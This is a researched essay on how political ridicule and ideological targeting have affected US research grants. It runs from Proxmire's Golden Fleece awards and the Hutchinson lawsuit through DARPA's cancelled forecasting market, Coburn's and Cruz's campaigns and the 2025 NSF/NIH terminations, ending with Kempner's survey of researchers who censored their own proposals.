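Proxmire gave the first award to NSF for spending $84,000 on a study of why people fall in love, led by the psychologist Ellen Berscheid at the University of Minnesota. He made a crude criticism of the method, objecting that love is not a science and that nobody would believe the answer, however much NSF spent. He added that he did not want the answer anyway, and that 200 million other Americans would rather keep the mystery. Berscheid replied that the study was part of a larger project on attraction and psychological dependence, which would be useful to therapists. Proxmire then attacked a $224,000 grant to the University of Wisconsin, where Elaine Hatfield (then Elaine Walster) had worked on "equity theory", the study of whether people feel they get a fair deal from their relationships.

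Both women received a flood of critical and even threatening letters and phone calls, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *All That's Gold Does Not Glitter*. Both believe that the stigma cost them federal funding, and they blame the press as much as Proxmire. Berscheid also blames the award for ending her marriage and her hopes of retiring early. Neither account identifies a particular proposal that NSF would otherwise have approved. But reviewers who turn down a proposal because they fear bad publicity are unlikely to admit it, so better evidence may not exist.

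The effect on NSF's procedures is easier to see. The University of Wisconsin's faculty senate complained that Proxmire should criticise NSF's policies and review criteria instead of individual scientists. Kasparek writes that Proxmire conceded the point and worked with NSF to improve how it approved and reported grants. Martin's doctoral thesis, *Fleecing the science of love* (2012), concludes that the award affected how NSF reviewed projects, allocated funding and publicised research. NSF was also under pressure from other sources. *Historical Perspectives on Challenges to Federal Research*, a conference paper, attributes the attacks on NSF grants in the mid-1970s to an economic crisis combined with political doubts about the benefits of funding science. The attacks eventually led to a long congressional hearing on NSF's peer review.

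The case of Ronald Hutchinson, another psychologist, is much better documented because he sued. In April 1975 Proxmire gave the second award to NSF, NASA and the Office of Naval Research for funding Hutchinson's work at a state mental hospital in Kalamazoo, Michigan. Hutchinson wanted an objective measure of aggression and studied how animals clenched their jaws under stress. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained that NASA and the Navy were interested because they had to confine people in close quarters for long periods in space and under the sea. Proxmire's press release called the research transparently worthless and said that Hutchinson had "made a fortune from his monkeys". Proxmire sent it to 275 members of the news media and repeated the story in a newsletter to about 100,000 people.

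According to Irion, in *What Proxmire's Golden fleece Did For--And To--Science*, the agencies had given Hutchinson about $500,000 over a decade. They withdrew one by one over the next two years. (The Supreme Court put the sum at almost half a million dollars over seven years, and noted that both sides later gave higher estimates.) Proxmire reported in February 1976 that the agencies had dropped all the studies of why monkeys clench their jaws. This is probably the clearest case of funding stopping after a Golden Fleece award for research.

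Even here, other explanations are possible. The hospital's research department closed in June 1975, two months after the award, and Hutchinson moved to a non-profit foundation, taking his funding with him. The award may have caused the closure, or the closure may have been coming anyway and made him less attractive to funders.

Proxmire's assistant, Morton Schwartz, also contacted several of the agencies after the announcement. Schwartz testified that he only discussed the research with them, but Hutchinson believed Schwartz was pressing them to end the grants. *Golden Fleece Award* (2025), a history by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group that has revived the award, notes that Proxmire chaired an appropriations subcommittee during his career. An official might have taken such a call as a warning about the agency's budget. If so, at least some of the damage that people attribute to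 Proxmire's jokes came from his power over funding.

### Hutchinson v. Proxmire

Hutchinson sued Proxmire and Schwartz for defamation in April 1976. Two lower courts ruled for Proxmire, partly because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause prevents anyone from suing members of Congress over what they say in a debate. The Supreme Court reversed them by eight votes to one in June 1979.

The Court held that the clause protects a speech in the Senate but not a press release or newsletter, even one that repeats the speech almost word for word. Proxmire had testified that most senators do not read the Congressional Record and may notice a speech only when someone hands them a press release. The Court was willing to assume that such releases influence votes, but it did not regard them as part of the Senate's deliberations, because they give one member's views to people outside. Proxmire was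 not sure that he had delivered the speech aloud, but the Court assumed, without deciding, that printing it in the Record gave him the same immunity.

The case also depended on how much Hutchinson had to prove. A public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The lower courts had treated Hutchinson as a public figure, partly because he had sought public grants and newspapers had printed his reply to the award. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that newspapers had wanted his reply only because of the award, and that people accused of defamation cannot create their own defence by making the claimant a public figure. It added that if accepting a grant were enough, every publicly funded researcher would be a public figure.

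The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Proxmire had defamed Hutchinson, and the two men settled in March 1980. Proxmire paid $10,000 plus $5,131.92 in court costs out of his own pocket, and stated publicly that he had not intended to disparage the research. The Senate at first paid for his defence, which cost nearly $125,000, and Senator Barry Goldwater pointed out that Proxmire was taking federal money to defend his attacks on people who took federal money. Proxmire gradually repaid the Senate.

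The ruling gives mocked researchers only limited protection. A senator can still say anything about them on the floor. Outside Congress, a defamation claim needs a false statement of fact, and most jokes contain none. When the appeals court considered which parts of the press release might be defamatory falsehoods, it picked out the hints that Hutchinson had made a personal fortune and that his research was "perhaps duplicative", but not the puns about monkeys. Because of the lawsuit, a Proxmire staff member with a law degree began to check the awards, and later ones avoided naming people.

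### No count of the damage

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many Golden Fleece awards went to research, or how often the funding then stopped. The total number of awards is also uncertain. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Senator William Proxmire (1915-2005)* gives 159, the last in 1987, while Taxpayers for Common Sense gives 168, the last in December 1988. The higher figure is probably closer, because the psychologist Michael Domjan received an award in 1988 for research on the sexual behaviour of Japanese quail. The society has put most of the press releases online, as Proxmire's *Golden Fleece Awards, 1975-1987*, with a 12-page list, so a reader could sort the awards by subject, but tracing what happened to each grant would be much harder.

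Most of the awards were for financial mismanagement and wasteful local building projects, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Only a minority went to science, and few of those to behavioural research, but these few got the most sensational coverage.

The known cases also turned out differently. Domjan found the experience very disturbing but thinks it had little effect on his career. In 1976 Proxmire mocked Robert Baron, a psychologist, for studying the effect of "scantily clad women" on male drivers in Chicago. Baron's dean advised him to keep quiet, but he explained to reporters that his subject was heat and aggression and that the study had cost taxpayers nothing. The press turned against Proxmire, who backed off.

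By the early 1980s the award had lost much of its force. Its novelty had worn off, and federal agencies, which had at first refused to give out information, had learned to explain behavioural research to journalists before anyone attacked it. Hutchinson's losses in 1975 and 1976 may therefore reflect an agency's first encounter with this kind of publicity more than the usual effect of such publicity.

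### The case for the awards, and the Golden Goose

Proxmire based some of his awards for research on serious objections that did not depend on how a study's title sounded. In 1981 he criticised NSF for spending $144,012 to test basic economic principles on pigeons, including whether they switch to cheaper food when prices change. According to RealClearInvestigations' *Throwback Thursday* (2023), he accepted that the methods were sound but said that researchers already knew the answer. Another award concerned an NSF contract for an impartial study of consumer legislation. RealClearPolicy's *Throwback Thursday* (2022) reports that Proxmire complained that the money had gone to a research centre with an "overwhelming bias in favor of the credit industry", and compared this to asking the Air Force whether it needed the B-1 bomber.

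Proxmire generally defended the award by arguing that one vivid example discourages waste better than broad complaints about government spending. Taxpayers for Common Sense claims that "a number of" the programmes he targeted ended or changed as a result, saving millions of dollars, but it does not list them. The group is hardly neutral, since Proxmire passed the award on to it and made its first donation.

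Its other claim is that the award made everyone who handled or sought public money take extra care. That is plainly a benefit when an Army office is about to spend $6,000 on a 17-page guide to buying Worcestershire sauce, which Proxmire mocked in 1981. But extra care may also lead a psychologist to avoid any research topic that sounds odd, which Hatfield calls a "chilling effect". The defenders and critics therefore partly agree about what the award did, but disagree about whether it was good for research. Some of Proxmire's staff thought certain awards were petty, and over the years he shifted from judging the merits of research towards targeting embarrassing expenses.

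An essay published by the Hoover Institution, a think tank, attacks the research more directly. Its author thinks public money should go only to studies that follow recognised methods, serve the national interest and ask nontrivial questions, and is astonished that the studies of love and jaw-clenching passed peer review. The author concedes that such grants are a small share of federal research spending and that some mockery is ignorant. Sarah Palin, a former vice-presidential candidate, once ridiculed research on fruit flies, from which biologists have learned a great deal about genes and ageing. But the author insists that some of the mocked research doesn't deserve a defence.

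Congressman Jim Cooper proposed the Golden Goose Award in response to the mockery of research grants, and a group of research organisations launched it in 2012. It honours federally funded studies that looked obscure but led to major breakthroughs, according to the Association of American Universities' *The Golden Goose Award*. One such breakthrough refutes the argument that a study must be worthless because it sounds silly.

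The award cannot be used to estimate how often odd-sounding research succeeds, because silly-sounding studies that led nowhere are not eligible. The Golden Fleece has another selection effect, since Proxmire chose targets that were easy to mock. In a Scientific American article on the Golden Goose, a researcher named Eng admits that much research does not end in major discoveries, but doubts that anyone can predict which projects will. If Eng is right, the best argument for odd-sounding research is that nobody can identify the successes in advance, and this argument does not depend on how many successes the award has honored.

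The most popular success story seems to be partly a legend. According to Scientific American, Proxmire mocked the Department of Agriculture for spending $250,000 on the sex life of the screwworm, a livestock parasite. Scientists had found that the females mate only once, so they released large numbers of sterile males and eradicated the pest, saving the livestock industry billions of dollars. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Miser, Not an Ideologue* also describes an award for screwworm research, but calls it an NSF project. The research was real and extremely valuable, and it won a Golden Goose in 2016. But it was done between the 1930s and the 1950s, long before the first Golden Fleece, and Proxmire's surviving papers contain no sign of such an award. The mockery probably never happened, and people who wanted a perfect example appear to have added it to the story.

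### A market in forecasts

Hutchinson's funders took two years to withdraw, but in July 2003 the Pentagon abandoned the Policy Analysis Market the day after two senators held a press conference about it. The market was meant to forecast events in the Middle East by letting people bet on them. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, sponsored the project and first called for proposals in 2001, under the title "Electronic Market-Based Decision Support". The economist Robin Hanson, who helped design the market, gives a detailed account in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

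In a market of this kind, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If the contract sells for 35 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 35% likely can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is less likely will sell. The price therefore works as the traders' combined estimate of the probability. Hanson's team planned about a hundred basic markets. Every quarter, traders would forecast political instability, economic growth, military activity and American involvement in each of eight countries, along with a few wider figures, such as world trade and the number of Western deaths from terrorism.

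Traders could also bet on combinations of events, which was the most original part of the design. Looney (2004), in *DARPA's Policy Analysis Market for Intelligence*, reproduces an example from the project's website, with these prices:

| | Iraqi regime survives a month of war | Iraqi regime does not survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's monarchy falls | $0.30 | $0.05 | $0.35 |
| Jordan's monarchy does not fall | $0.20 | $0.45 | $0.65 |
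| Total | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The monarchy has a 35% chance of falling overall. The chance is 60% (0.30 ÷ 0.50) if the Iraqi regime survives the first month and 10% (0.05 ÷ 0.50) if it does not. An official could use the same calculation to estimate how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect the country's stability.

With so many combinations, a trader might find nobody to trade with. In an early trial, a dozen students made only about a dozen trades over several days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then designed software that would always offer a price, even though it would lose money on average. In laboratory tests, six traders using such methods set 255 separate prices in five minutes. The designers budgeted $50,000 for the losses, so they limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

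It was reasonable to doubt that the market would work. Looney thinks DARPA put too much faith in the theory that market prices quickly reflect all available information. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors singled out the maker of the faulty part months before the official inquiry did. After the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, they blamed the same company again, apparently wrongly. Looney expected the market to produce useful forecasts on broad questions, such as Saudi economic growth, but to be much less help in predicting imminent attacks.

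In *Hayekian markets reconsidered*, the blogger Daniel (2003) complained that nobody seemed clear about who could trade or what they could trade, and that the website consisted of five static pages. Hanson later answered similar criticism by saying the team had tested prototype software and had been a month away from starting with 100 users.

### Two senators and three examples

Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project on 28 July 2003. Wyden called it "a federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" and said the idea was ridiculous and grotesque. Dorgan called it "incredibly stupid" and an appalling waste of taxpayers' money, according to Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future*. They had found three examples on the project's website: a North Korean missile attack, a coup against Jordan's king and the murder of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The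 Pentagon cancelled the project the next morning. Hanson says that before the cancellation nobody from Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether the team could remove the offending parts, and that DARPA said nothing.

Hanson calls the accusation false, because the team had no plans for bets on individual terrorist attacks. The examples appeared faintly in the background of a sample screen, and Looney confirms that assassinations were not on the official list of markets. The senators exaggerated, but they did not invent the examples, and DARPA and its contractors had made it easy to exaggerate. The website also invited visitors to suggest more topics, which Klarreich (2003), in *Best Guess*, calls a public relations blunder. In May, DARPA had described the wider research programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

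Some critics feared that terrorists would bet on their own attacks. The limit on bets makes this an implausible way to get rich, and Looney notes that anyone planning an attack could already make far more on the stock or oil markets. People who think it wrong for a government to invite anyone to profit from forecasting deaths could still object, even if the profit were only a few dollars.

In a working paper summarised by Econlib (2005), Hanson later studied whether better-informed journalists viewed the market more favourably. Independent raters scored 396 pieces of media coverage for favourability on a seven-point scale, and Hanson compared the scores with six signs that a writer was well informed. Articles tended to be more favourable if they mentioned someone with first-hand knowledge, appeared longer after the uproar, were longer, or reported news instead of giving opinions. Coverage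 in more prestigious or less frequent publications also tended to be more favourable. Hanson concluded that policy had followed uninformed opinion.

Hanson had an obvious interest in this result, although using independent raters reduced the risk of bias in the scores. The correlations are harder to interpret. The people with first-hand knowledge were mainly those who had worked on the project, so an article that mentioned them was likely to include their side. Later articles may have been kinder because their authors knew more, or because writers who just found the idea repellent had moved on. One reader of Econlib suggested that it takes time to develop a rationale for a bad idea. But the order of events does support a narrower version of Hanson's complaint, since the Pentagon made its decision before the longer and more favourable articles appeared.

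### Ridicule, outrage and Poindexter

Ridicule in the strict sense seems to have been a minor cause of the cancellation. "Incredibly stupid" presents the project as laughable, but "grotesque" expresses disgust. *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), a statement from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, called the market "morally questionable" and complained that schools and fire departments needed the $8 million that the White House wanted to spend on it over two years. The project already had a dull title, which did not help once people had read the examples, because someone who objects to betting on an assassination will object whatever the market is called.

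Wyden also had another motive. In the same statement, he said he hoped the cancellation would be a step towards closing Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan to search commercial databases on millions of Americans for signs of terrorism. The retired admiral John Poindexter ran the office responsible for both projects. He had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra affair, the 1980s scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, which made it easy to distrust him with private data. Hanson says that he never met Poindexter, and the forecasting project began before Poindexter joined DARPA. But the project was part of Poindexter's office, and by July the Senate, though not the House, had already voted to remove all of the office's funding over privacy concerns.

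The market was therefore in danger before anyone ridiculed it or called it immoral. Poindexter left the Pentagon in August, and about two months after the press conference the government ended all of his office's research. Even if the senators had never looked at the website, the market would probably have lost its funding that autumn unless DARPA had moved it elsewhere. The outrage best explains why the Pentagon cancelled it in a day, and the dispute over Poindexter's office helps explain why nobody there was willing to defend it. Other parts of the government later paid for research on forecasting.

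## Votes and grant cancellations in numbers

The Pentagon's forecasting market is well known partly because it ended in a day. Roll-call votes and databases of cancelled grants also include less memorable cases, so they should better show how often ridicule leads to researchers losing funding. But someone has to decide what each count includes, and the people who compiled the main ones were not trying to measure ridicule.

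### A senator against political science

Senator Tom Coburn of Oklahoma tried for years to stop NSF from funding political science, on which it spent roughly $10 million a year. According to Science (2013), NSF provided 95% of federal support for academic political science.

In 2009 Senator Tom Coburn proposed an amendment to end the NSF's political science programme. In a paper titled *Coburn Amendment 2631*, his staff made the case largely by listing grants that sound pointless, such as $188,206 to find out why candidates make vague statements. They put "science" in quotation marks and recommended leaving theories of political behaviour to "CNN, pollsters, pundits" and others. They also argued that the $91.3 million the NSF had spent on political science over ten years would have done more good in biology, chemistry or physics, which is a serious argument about priorities that does not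 depend on ridiculing the grants.

The Senate rejected the amendment by 62 votes to 36 that November. Blackwell (2009), in *Tom Coburn can backward induce*, counted 68 roll-call votes on Coburn's amendments up to that October, and only 8 had passed. Blackwell thought that proposals with no chance of winning were an easy way for a senator to take a position. Since only 12% of Coburn's amendments passed across all subjects, this one would probably have failed whether or not mocking researchers is an effective tactic.

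Uscinski and Klofstad's *Who Likes Political Science?* (2010) looked for characteristics that predicted how each senator voted. It used a logit model, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the odds of a particular vote while holding the others constant. A post of the same title on the political science blog Good Authority (2010) quotes the main results. Senators with a bachelor's degree in political science were more likely to support the funding. The number of top-20 and top-50 political science PhD programmes in a senator's state and the share of constituents with an advanced degree also predicted the vote.

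These factors mattered even after the model accounted for party, which was a strong predictor. Good Authority lists five Democrats who voted for the amendment and nine Republicans who voted against it, so 84 of the 98 senators voted with most of their party. The study suggests that universities in a senator's state can protect a research programme, much as a laboratory in Maryland helped the asteroid mission. However, with only 98 votes, it is hard to separate the effects of state characteristics that tend to occur together, such as leading PhD programmes and many highly educated voters. The study also cannot measure the effect of ridicule, because Coburn made the same case to every senator.

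### The restriction of 2013

The House voted narrowly to end NSF's political science programme in 2012, but the bill never became law, according to the American Historical Association (2013). Coburn tried again in March 2013. He originally wanted to move the money to cancer research, but Senate rules did not let him shift it between accounts, so he proposed a weaker amendment. It banned NSF from funding political science unless the agency's director certified that a project promoted national security or the country's economic interests.

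The Senate adopted it by voice vote without debate (AAAS, 2013), and it became law within a week. In a statement from his office, *Senate Votes to Protect Wine Trains over White House Tours* (2013), Senator Tom Coburn said there was no reason to spend $251,000 studying Americans' attitudes towards the Senate "when citizens can figure that out for free".

On the same day, the Senate rejected two of Coburn's other amendments in recorded votes, by 54 to 45 and 51 to 48. His one success against research came by voice vote, which produces no list of names, so a count of roll calls alone would include the two defeats but miss the success. Blackwell's count of 68 votes also omits voice votes.

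NSF at first made only minimal changes. ScienceInsider's *NSF Cedes Little Ground on Political Science Reviews* (2013) describes the procedure the agency announced in June. Reviewers would judge proposals by the two usual criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and would also comment on whether a proposal met either of Coburn's criteria.

The following month NSF cancelled its August call for political science proposals, one of two each year. The restriction is a likelier explanation than the budget uncertainty NSF cited, because other calls in the same division went ahead as usual, according to Scientific American's *NSF Cancels Political Science Funding*. The uncertainty was real, though, since automatic cuts had just taken 5% from every civilian agency. Several political scientists suspected that NSF was waiting for the restriction to expire. A typical round attracted about 100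 proposals and funded 15% to 20% of them, so the cancellation probably stopped or delayed 15 to 20 grants.

Congress left the restriction out of the spending law that the President signed on 17 January 2014, after lobbying by scholarly societies, including the geographers' association AAG. The restriction had lasted less than ten months. A long-running survey of voters that Coburn's staff had singled out in 2009 was still receiving NSF money in 2013 under a five-year grant of $10 million.

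The attacks had a more lasting effect in 2019, when NSF replaced its Political Science Program with one programme on security and another on accountable institutions. Moustafa reports in *Political Science at the NSF* that NSF promised to fund the same research and wanted to make it less of a target for members of Congress. Moustafa invited the 189 researchers who had won standard grants in the old programme's last ten years to assess their own projects against the new programme descriptions.

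About 13% of respondents said they would not apply again. Of the rest, 14% thought they would have to change the substance of their project as well as its framing. Together, these two groups make up about a quarter of respondents. Their answers are predictions, not observed changes, and people who disliked the reform may have been more likely to reply. Still, the answers suggest that a change of name meant to protect research can also change the research itself.

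### The cancellations of 2025

Coburn needed a majority in Congress to restrict one small programme, but in 2025 the Trump administration stopped thousands of grants without a vote. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* cites data from Nature showing that NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants that year. Courts and agencies later reversed some of these decisions. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* puts the number at just over 3,800, with about $3 billion unspent. The lower figure may leave out grants whose funding had already been restored.

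Neither total is strong evidence about ridicule, because officials used several criteria to choose grants. One criterion was the university. Science reported that the administration froze or ended grants at several elite institutions, citing concerns such as a failure to deal with alleged antisemitism on campus. A physicist at one of these universities could lose a grant even if no official objected to the research.

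According to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts*, one research team counted 2,291 NIH grants terminated between February and August 2025 and another 1,534 frozen. *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations* explains that Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks the cuts, uses "frozen" for grants on hold at targeted institutions. If the research team used the word in the same sense, officials chose about 40% of the 3,825 grants by institution rather than by subject.

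In a student project, *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025) found diversity keywords in 68% of 1,986 terminated NSF grants. The share was 45% in California and 76% elsewhere. The administration was in a dispute with the University of California at the time, which probably explains the difference.

NIH also terminated every award in a programme called FIRST, regardless of what its researchers studied, according to *Impacts on faculty following political shifts and grant terminations*.

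Courts have reversed some of the cancellations. Eos reports that a judge ordered the restoration of hundreds of NSF and NIH grants in the University of California case, and that Harvard won its own lawsuit in September 2025. In August 2025, however, the Supreme Court suspended the part of a ruling that reversed NIH grant terminations, though it left in place the part against the directives behind many of them. Any total of restored grants is uncertain, because a court order does not prove that payments have resumed. Grant Witness lists such cases as "possibly reinstated".

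### Choosing grants by keyword

The other main method was keyword search. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz published a report on NSF grants for projects that began between January 2021 and April 2024. ProPublica explains that his committee staff searched the project descriptions for 699 terms, tried to allow for words with several meanings, and did not read every grant themselves. They flagged 3,483 grants worth $2.05 billion, over 10% of all NSF grants in the period, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Investigation Reveals How Biden-Harris Diverted Billions from Scientific Research*.

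Cruz released the full list in February 2025 and said that the grants promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist class warfare propaganda". His accusation was mainly ideological and presented the research as harmful, whereas Coburn had presented political science as a waste of money that anyone could laugh at.

A keyword search matches words regardless of context. One grant on Cruz's list paid $470,000 for a study of how mint plants evolved and spread across continents. As far as ProPublica could tell, the search flagged it because the description said that plants "diversify" and mentioned a young female scientist on the team.

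Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* estimates how common such errors were. The blog's author read 100 randomly chosen grants from the list and judged that 40 fitted Cruz's description, 40 did not and 20 were borderline. Most of the grants listed by mistake were for ordinary scientific proposals that ended with a sentence about outreach to women or minorities. NSF's review criteria encouraged such sentences, and federal law required the agency to support wider participation in science.

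With a sample of 100, the true share of errors could easily be from 30% to 50%, and another reader might classify some grants differently. Still, 40% of the list would be nearly 1,400 grants. The author thought that perhaps 10% to 20% of the listed grants were "extremely dumb", so Cruz could have found plenty to mock if his staff had read the descriptions.

NSF sent its first large batch of termination letters on 18 April 2025. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the 1,041 grants cancelled by 25 April and found 469 of them, or 45%, on Cruz's list. The list covered about a tenth of NSF's grants, so the overlap is much larger than chance would produce:

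| | On Cruz's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| NSF grants, January 2021 to April 2024 | 3,483 | About 31,000 |
| Cancelled by 25 April 2025 | 469 | 572 |
| Share cancelled | 13.5% | About 1.8% |

The right-hand column is approximate because it relies on Cruz's figure of "over 10%" and because some of the 572 grants began after April 2024. Even so, NSF seems to have cancelled listed grants about seven times as often as others.

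This does not show that being on the list caused the cancellations. NSF staff were running their own keyword search in February 2025, and *Science under Threat?* (2026) cites news reports that their terms closely followed Cruz's. *Mutually Assured Distrust and the Gyrations of Trump's Science Policy* (Evans, 2025) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, also searched grants for words from his list. Cruz's search terms may therefore have had more influence than his list of grants. Researchers could test this by comparing the listed grants with grants that contain the same words but began just after his search period ended. If NSF cancelled both groups equally often, being on the list made little difference.

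Miller and Zimmer (2025), in *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, report that NSF said it was ending awards that did not match its priorities, including work on DEI and misinformation. NSF also said that research on misinformation could infringe Americans' freedom of speech. DOGE called 402 of the cancelled grants "wasteful", but NSF's official explanation was ideological, and in this case there is little reason to think NSF was hiding a different motive.

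Researchers often had to guess why their grants were cancelled. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI and received no explanation. Fiesler suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in the grant's summary.

### Grants that survived with different words

NIH also used wording to decide which grants had to change. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, quote guidance from March 2025 that told staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that did not support DEI activities. They compared the summaries of continuing NIH awards in fiscal 2024 and 2025. Of the 5,461 summaries that contained a term from a later NIH screening list in 2024, 40% contained none in 2025. In the previous year, 4 of 5,242 summaries had lost all such terms.

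Some of the research may have changed too. Xie and colleagues examined 70 projects whose new summaries no longer named the racial or ethnic group studied, and found that the aims concerning that group had changed in 49 of them. They could not tell who had made the edits or whether the scientists were doing anything different in practice.

The sample contains only awards that NIH continued to fund, so it cannot show whether rewording saved these grants or how many reworded grants NIH cancelled anyway. A separate analysis of 55,302 active awards suggests that rewording had limits. NIH terminated awards that named sexual and gender minorities more often than others, by 38 percentage points, even after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of listed terms, the institute and the type of grant. In these cases, NIH seems to have objected to the people the research was about, and changing a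 few words would not have removed that objection.

### How often does mockery succeed?

Members of Congress made at least five well-documented attempts between 2003 and 2014 to stop NIH or NSF from funding research they considered frivolous or objectionable. In 2003, Congressman Patrick Toomey tried and failed to cancel a few NIH grants, mostly for research on sexuality. The other four attempts concerned political science, and only the 2013 restriction became law. One success in five is a weak basis for an estimate, because four of the attempts had the same target and nobody has listed the occasions when a member mocked a grant and then did nothing.

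The 2025 cancellations provide much larger numbers but almost no information about ridicule, because the databases do not record whether a politician had mocked a grant. The nearest substitute is whether the grant appeared on Cruz's list. If every listing counted as mockery, and every cancellation of a listed grant as its result, ridicule would have succeeded in 13.5% of cases by 25 April 2025. Both assumptions favor the theory that ridicule works far too much. The rate may have risen later, since NSF cancelled several hundred more grants that year.

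These counts also leave out grants that never began. Ithaka S+R reports that NIH and NSF made about 25% fewer new awards in 2025 than was typical over the previous decade. The money for some of the missing awards may have gone into larger awards to other researchers, and officials may have rejected some proposals because they disliked the title.

A researcher could estimate the effect of ridicule more directly by starting with the projects that were mocked. Coburn's 2009 paper alone names more than a dozen, most with an amount and an award number. The researcher could check whether the grant recipients received NSF money again and compare them with others who had won similar grants in the same years.

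## How researchers react when their grants are mocked

Some researchers keep their grants after politicians mock them but then change what they study. The most detailed evidence of this comes from Congressman Patrick Toomey's failed attempt to cancel five NIH grants in 2003. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) examines what the researchers did differently afterwards.

### A two-vote margin and the wrong list

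Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered his amendment on 10 July, while the House was debating the bill that funded NIH. Four of the grants concerned sex: they funded studies of older men's sexual behaviour, of drug use and HIV risk among Asian sex workers in San Francisco, of the health of gay and transgender Native Americans, and of how mood and sexual arousal affect risk-taking. The fifth, which Toomey added on the floor, funded research on people and their environment in a Chinese panda reserve. According to *Amendments to Labor/HHS Appropriations* (2003), a guide to the day's proposals, the first four cost about $1.5 million a year and the panda study $233,100. The five grants together came to about 0.006% of the House bill's money for NIH.

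The amendment required NIH to spend the money on other research, so a wish to cut the deficit cannot explain it. Toomey's main argument was about priorities. He said families came to his office asking for help with fatal diseases, and that these studies deserved the money less. But he also asked "who thinks this stuff up?", according to the Congressional Record (2003). He called the grants "ridiculous" in his October press release *Toomey Applauds Hearing on NIH Oversight* (2003).

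Ralph Regula, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the bill, replied that critics were judging each grant by one paragraph in a database, when an application could run to several hundred pages. He warned that the amendment would "put a chill on medical research". David Obey, the senior Democrat, said that Senator Proxmire had once made fun of a study of Polish pigs that led to a new blood pressure medicine. Obey admitted that he too had no idea what the five grants Toomey had targeted were for.

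Each side had ten minutes to speak. The public affairs director of a large federation of biology societies told Genome Biology (2003) that the amendment came up too quickly for the federation's leaders to consider it. The House rejected it by 212 votes to 210. It would have passed if two members had not switched from yes to no before the vote closed, although three others switched from no to yes. COSSA's *Washington Update* (2003), the newsletter of a social science lobby, points out that Congressman Randy Cunningham spoke against the amendment and then voted for it. He had said in his speech that he would not support any of the studies if asked, so he may have found it awkward to vote for them.

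In October, Republicans at a hearing asked the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of the five grants and five more. When NIH asked for the list of ten, a committee staff member sent the wrong document. It named 157 researchers with more than 200 grants worth $100 million, according to California Healthline's *NIH Notifies Researchers That Congress Questions Some HIV/AIDS, Sexuality Studies*. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobby group, had compiled it. A slide in Kempner's *How Do Scientists React to Controversy?* quotes one of the group's leaders complaining of "smarmy projects" that do not pass "the straight-face test", which is more or less a test for the giggle factor.

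The Republicans apologised and told NIH to ignore the list, but Zerhouni had every grant on it reviewed. NIH staff phoned the researchers to ask about the value of their work. One of them, who studied teenagers' misconceptions about birth control, told CBS News that she was now unsure whether to go ahead with a follow-up study. Some of the alarm therefore came from NIH's response to the list. In January 2004 Zerhouni told Congress that all the studies were scientifically sound, and every grant kept its funding.

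### What the researchers changed

Between October 2005 and June 2006, Kempner, a sociologist, interviewed 30 of the researchers by telephone for about an hour each. Eight of the ten whose grants Republicans had singled out in Congress took part. Kempner chose the others at random from the longer list, taking extra junior and mid-career academics because full professors dominated it. Kempner then used the interviews to write questions for an online survey, which went to all 162 researchers involved. By October 2006, 82 (51%) had completed it.

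About half of the respondents (51%) said that they had removed "red flag" words from the titles and summaries of later NIH proposals. The words included "gay", "AIDS", "needle-exchange" and "sex workers", which one researcher replaced with "women at risk". Most thought the changes were cosmetic, although some complained that the new wording made new research harder to find.

A total of 24% changed the research itself, with 7% reframing a study to make it less sensitive and 17% dropping a study or deciding not to renew one. One researcher gave up studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples. Another put off resubmitting a proposal about men who have sex with men, even though reviewers had already commented on it.

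Four people changed careers. Two moved to research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research. A quarter of the 82 respondents said they were now more likely to seek money outside NIH, but 74 had already applied to NIH again. In interviews, researchers said only federal grants could pay for studies as large as theirs.

About 10% of the researchers said that the controversy had strengthened their commitment to finish the research and publicise it, and several regarded a place on the list as a badge of honour. But these same researchers also censored themselves.

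While 55% of respondents agreed that NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, only 34% thought that their own chances had fallen. Kempner suggests that researchers felt safe because they had changed their proposals. They may also have been confident because they had won NIH grants before.

It is not clear how far NIH encouraged the rewording. Researchers told Kempner that the agency's project officers often recommended it, and a few said the advice sometimes amounted to proposing a different project. But Raynard Kington, then NIH's acting director, said in Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?* that the agency had not encouraged anyone to change their wording. Both accounts could be true if individual officers gave the advice informally.

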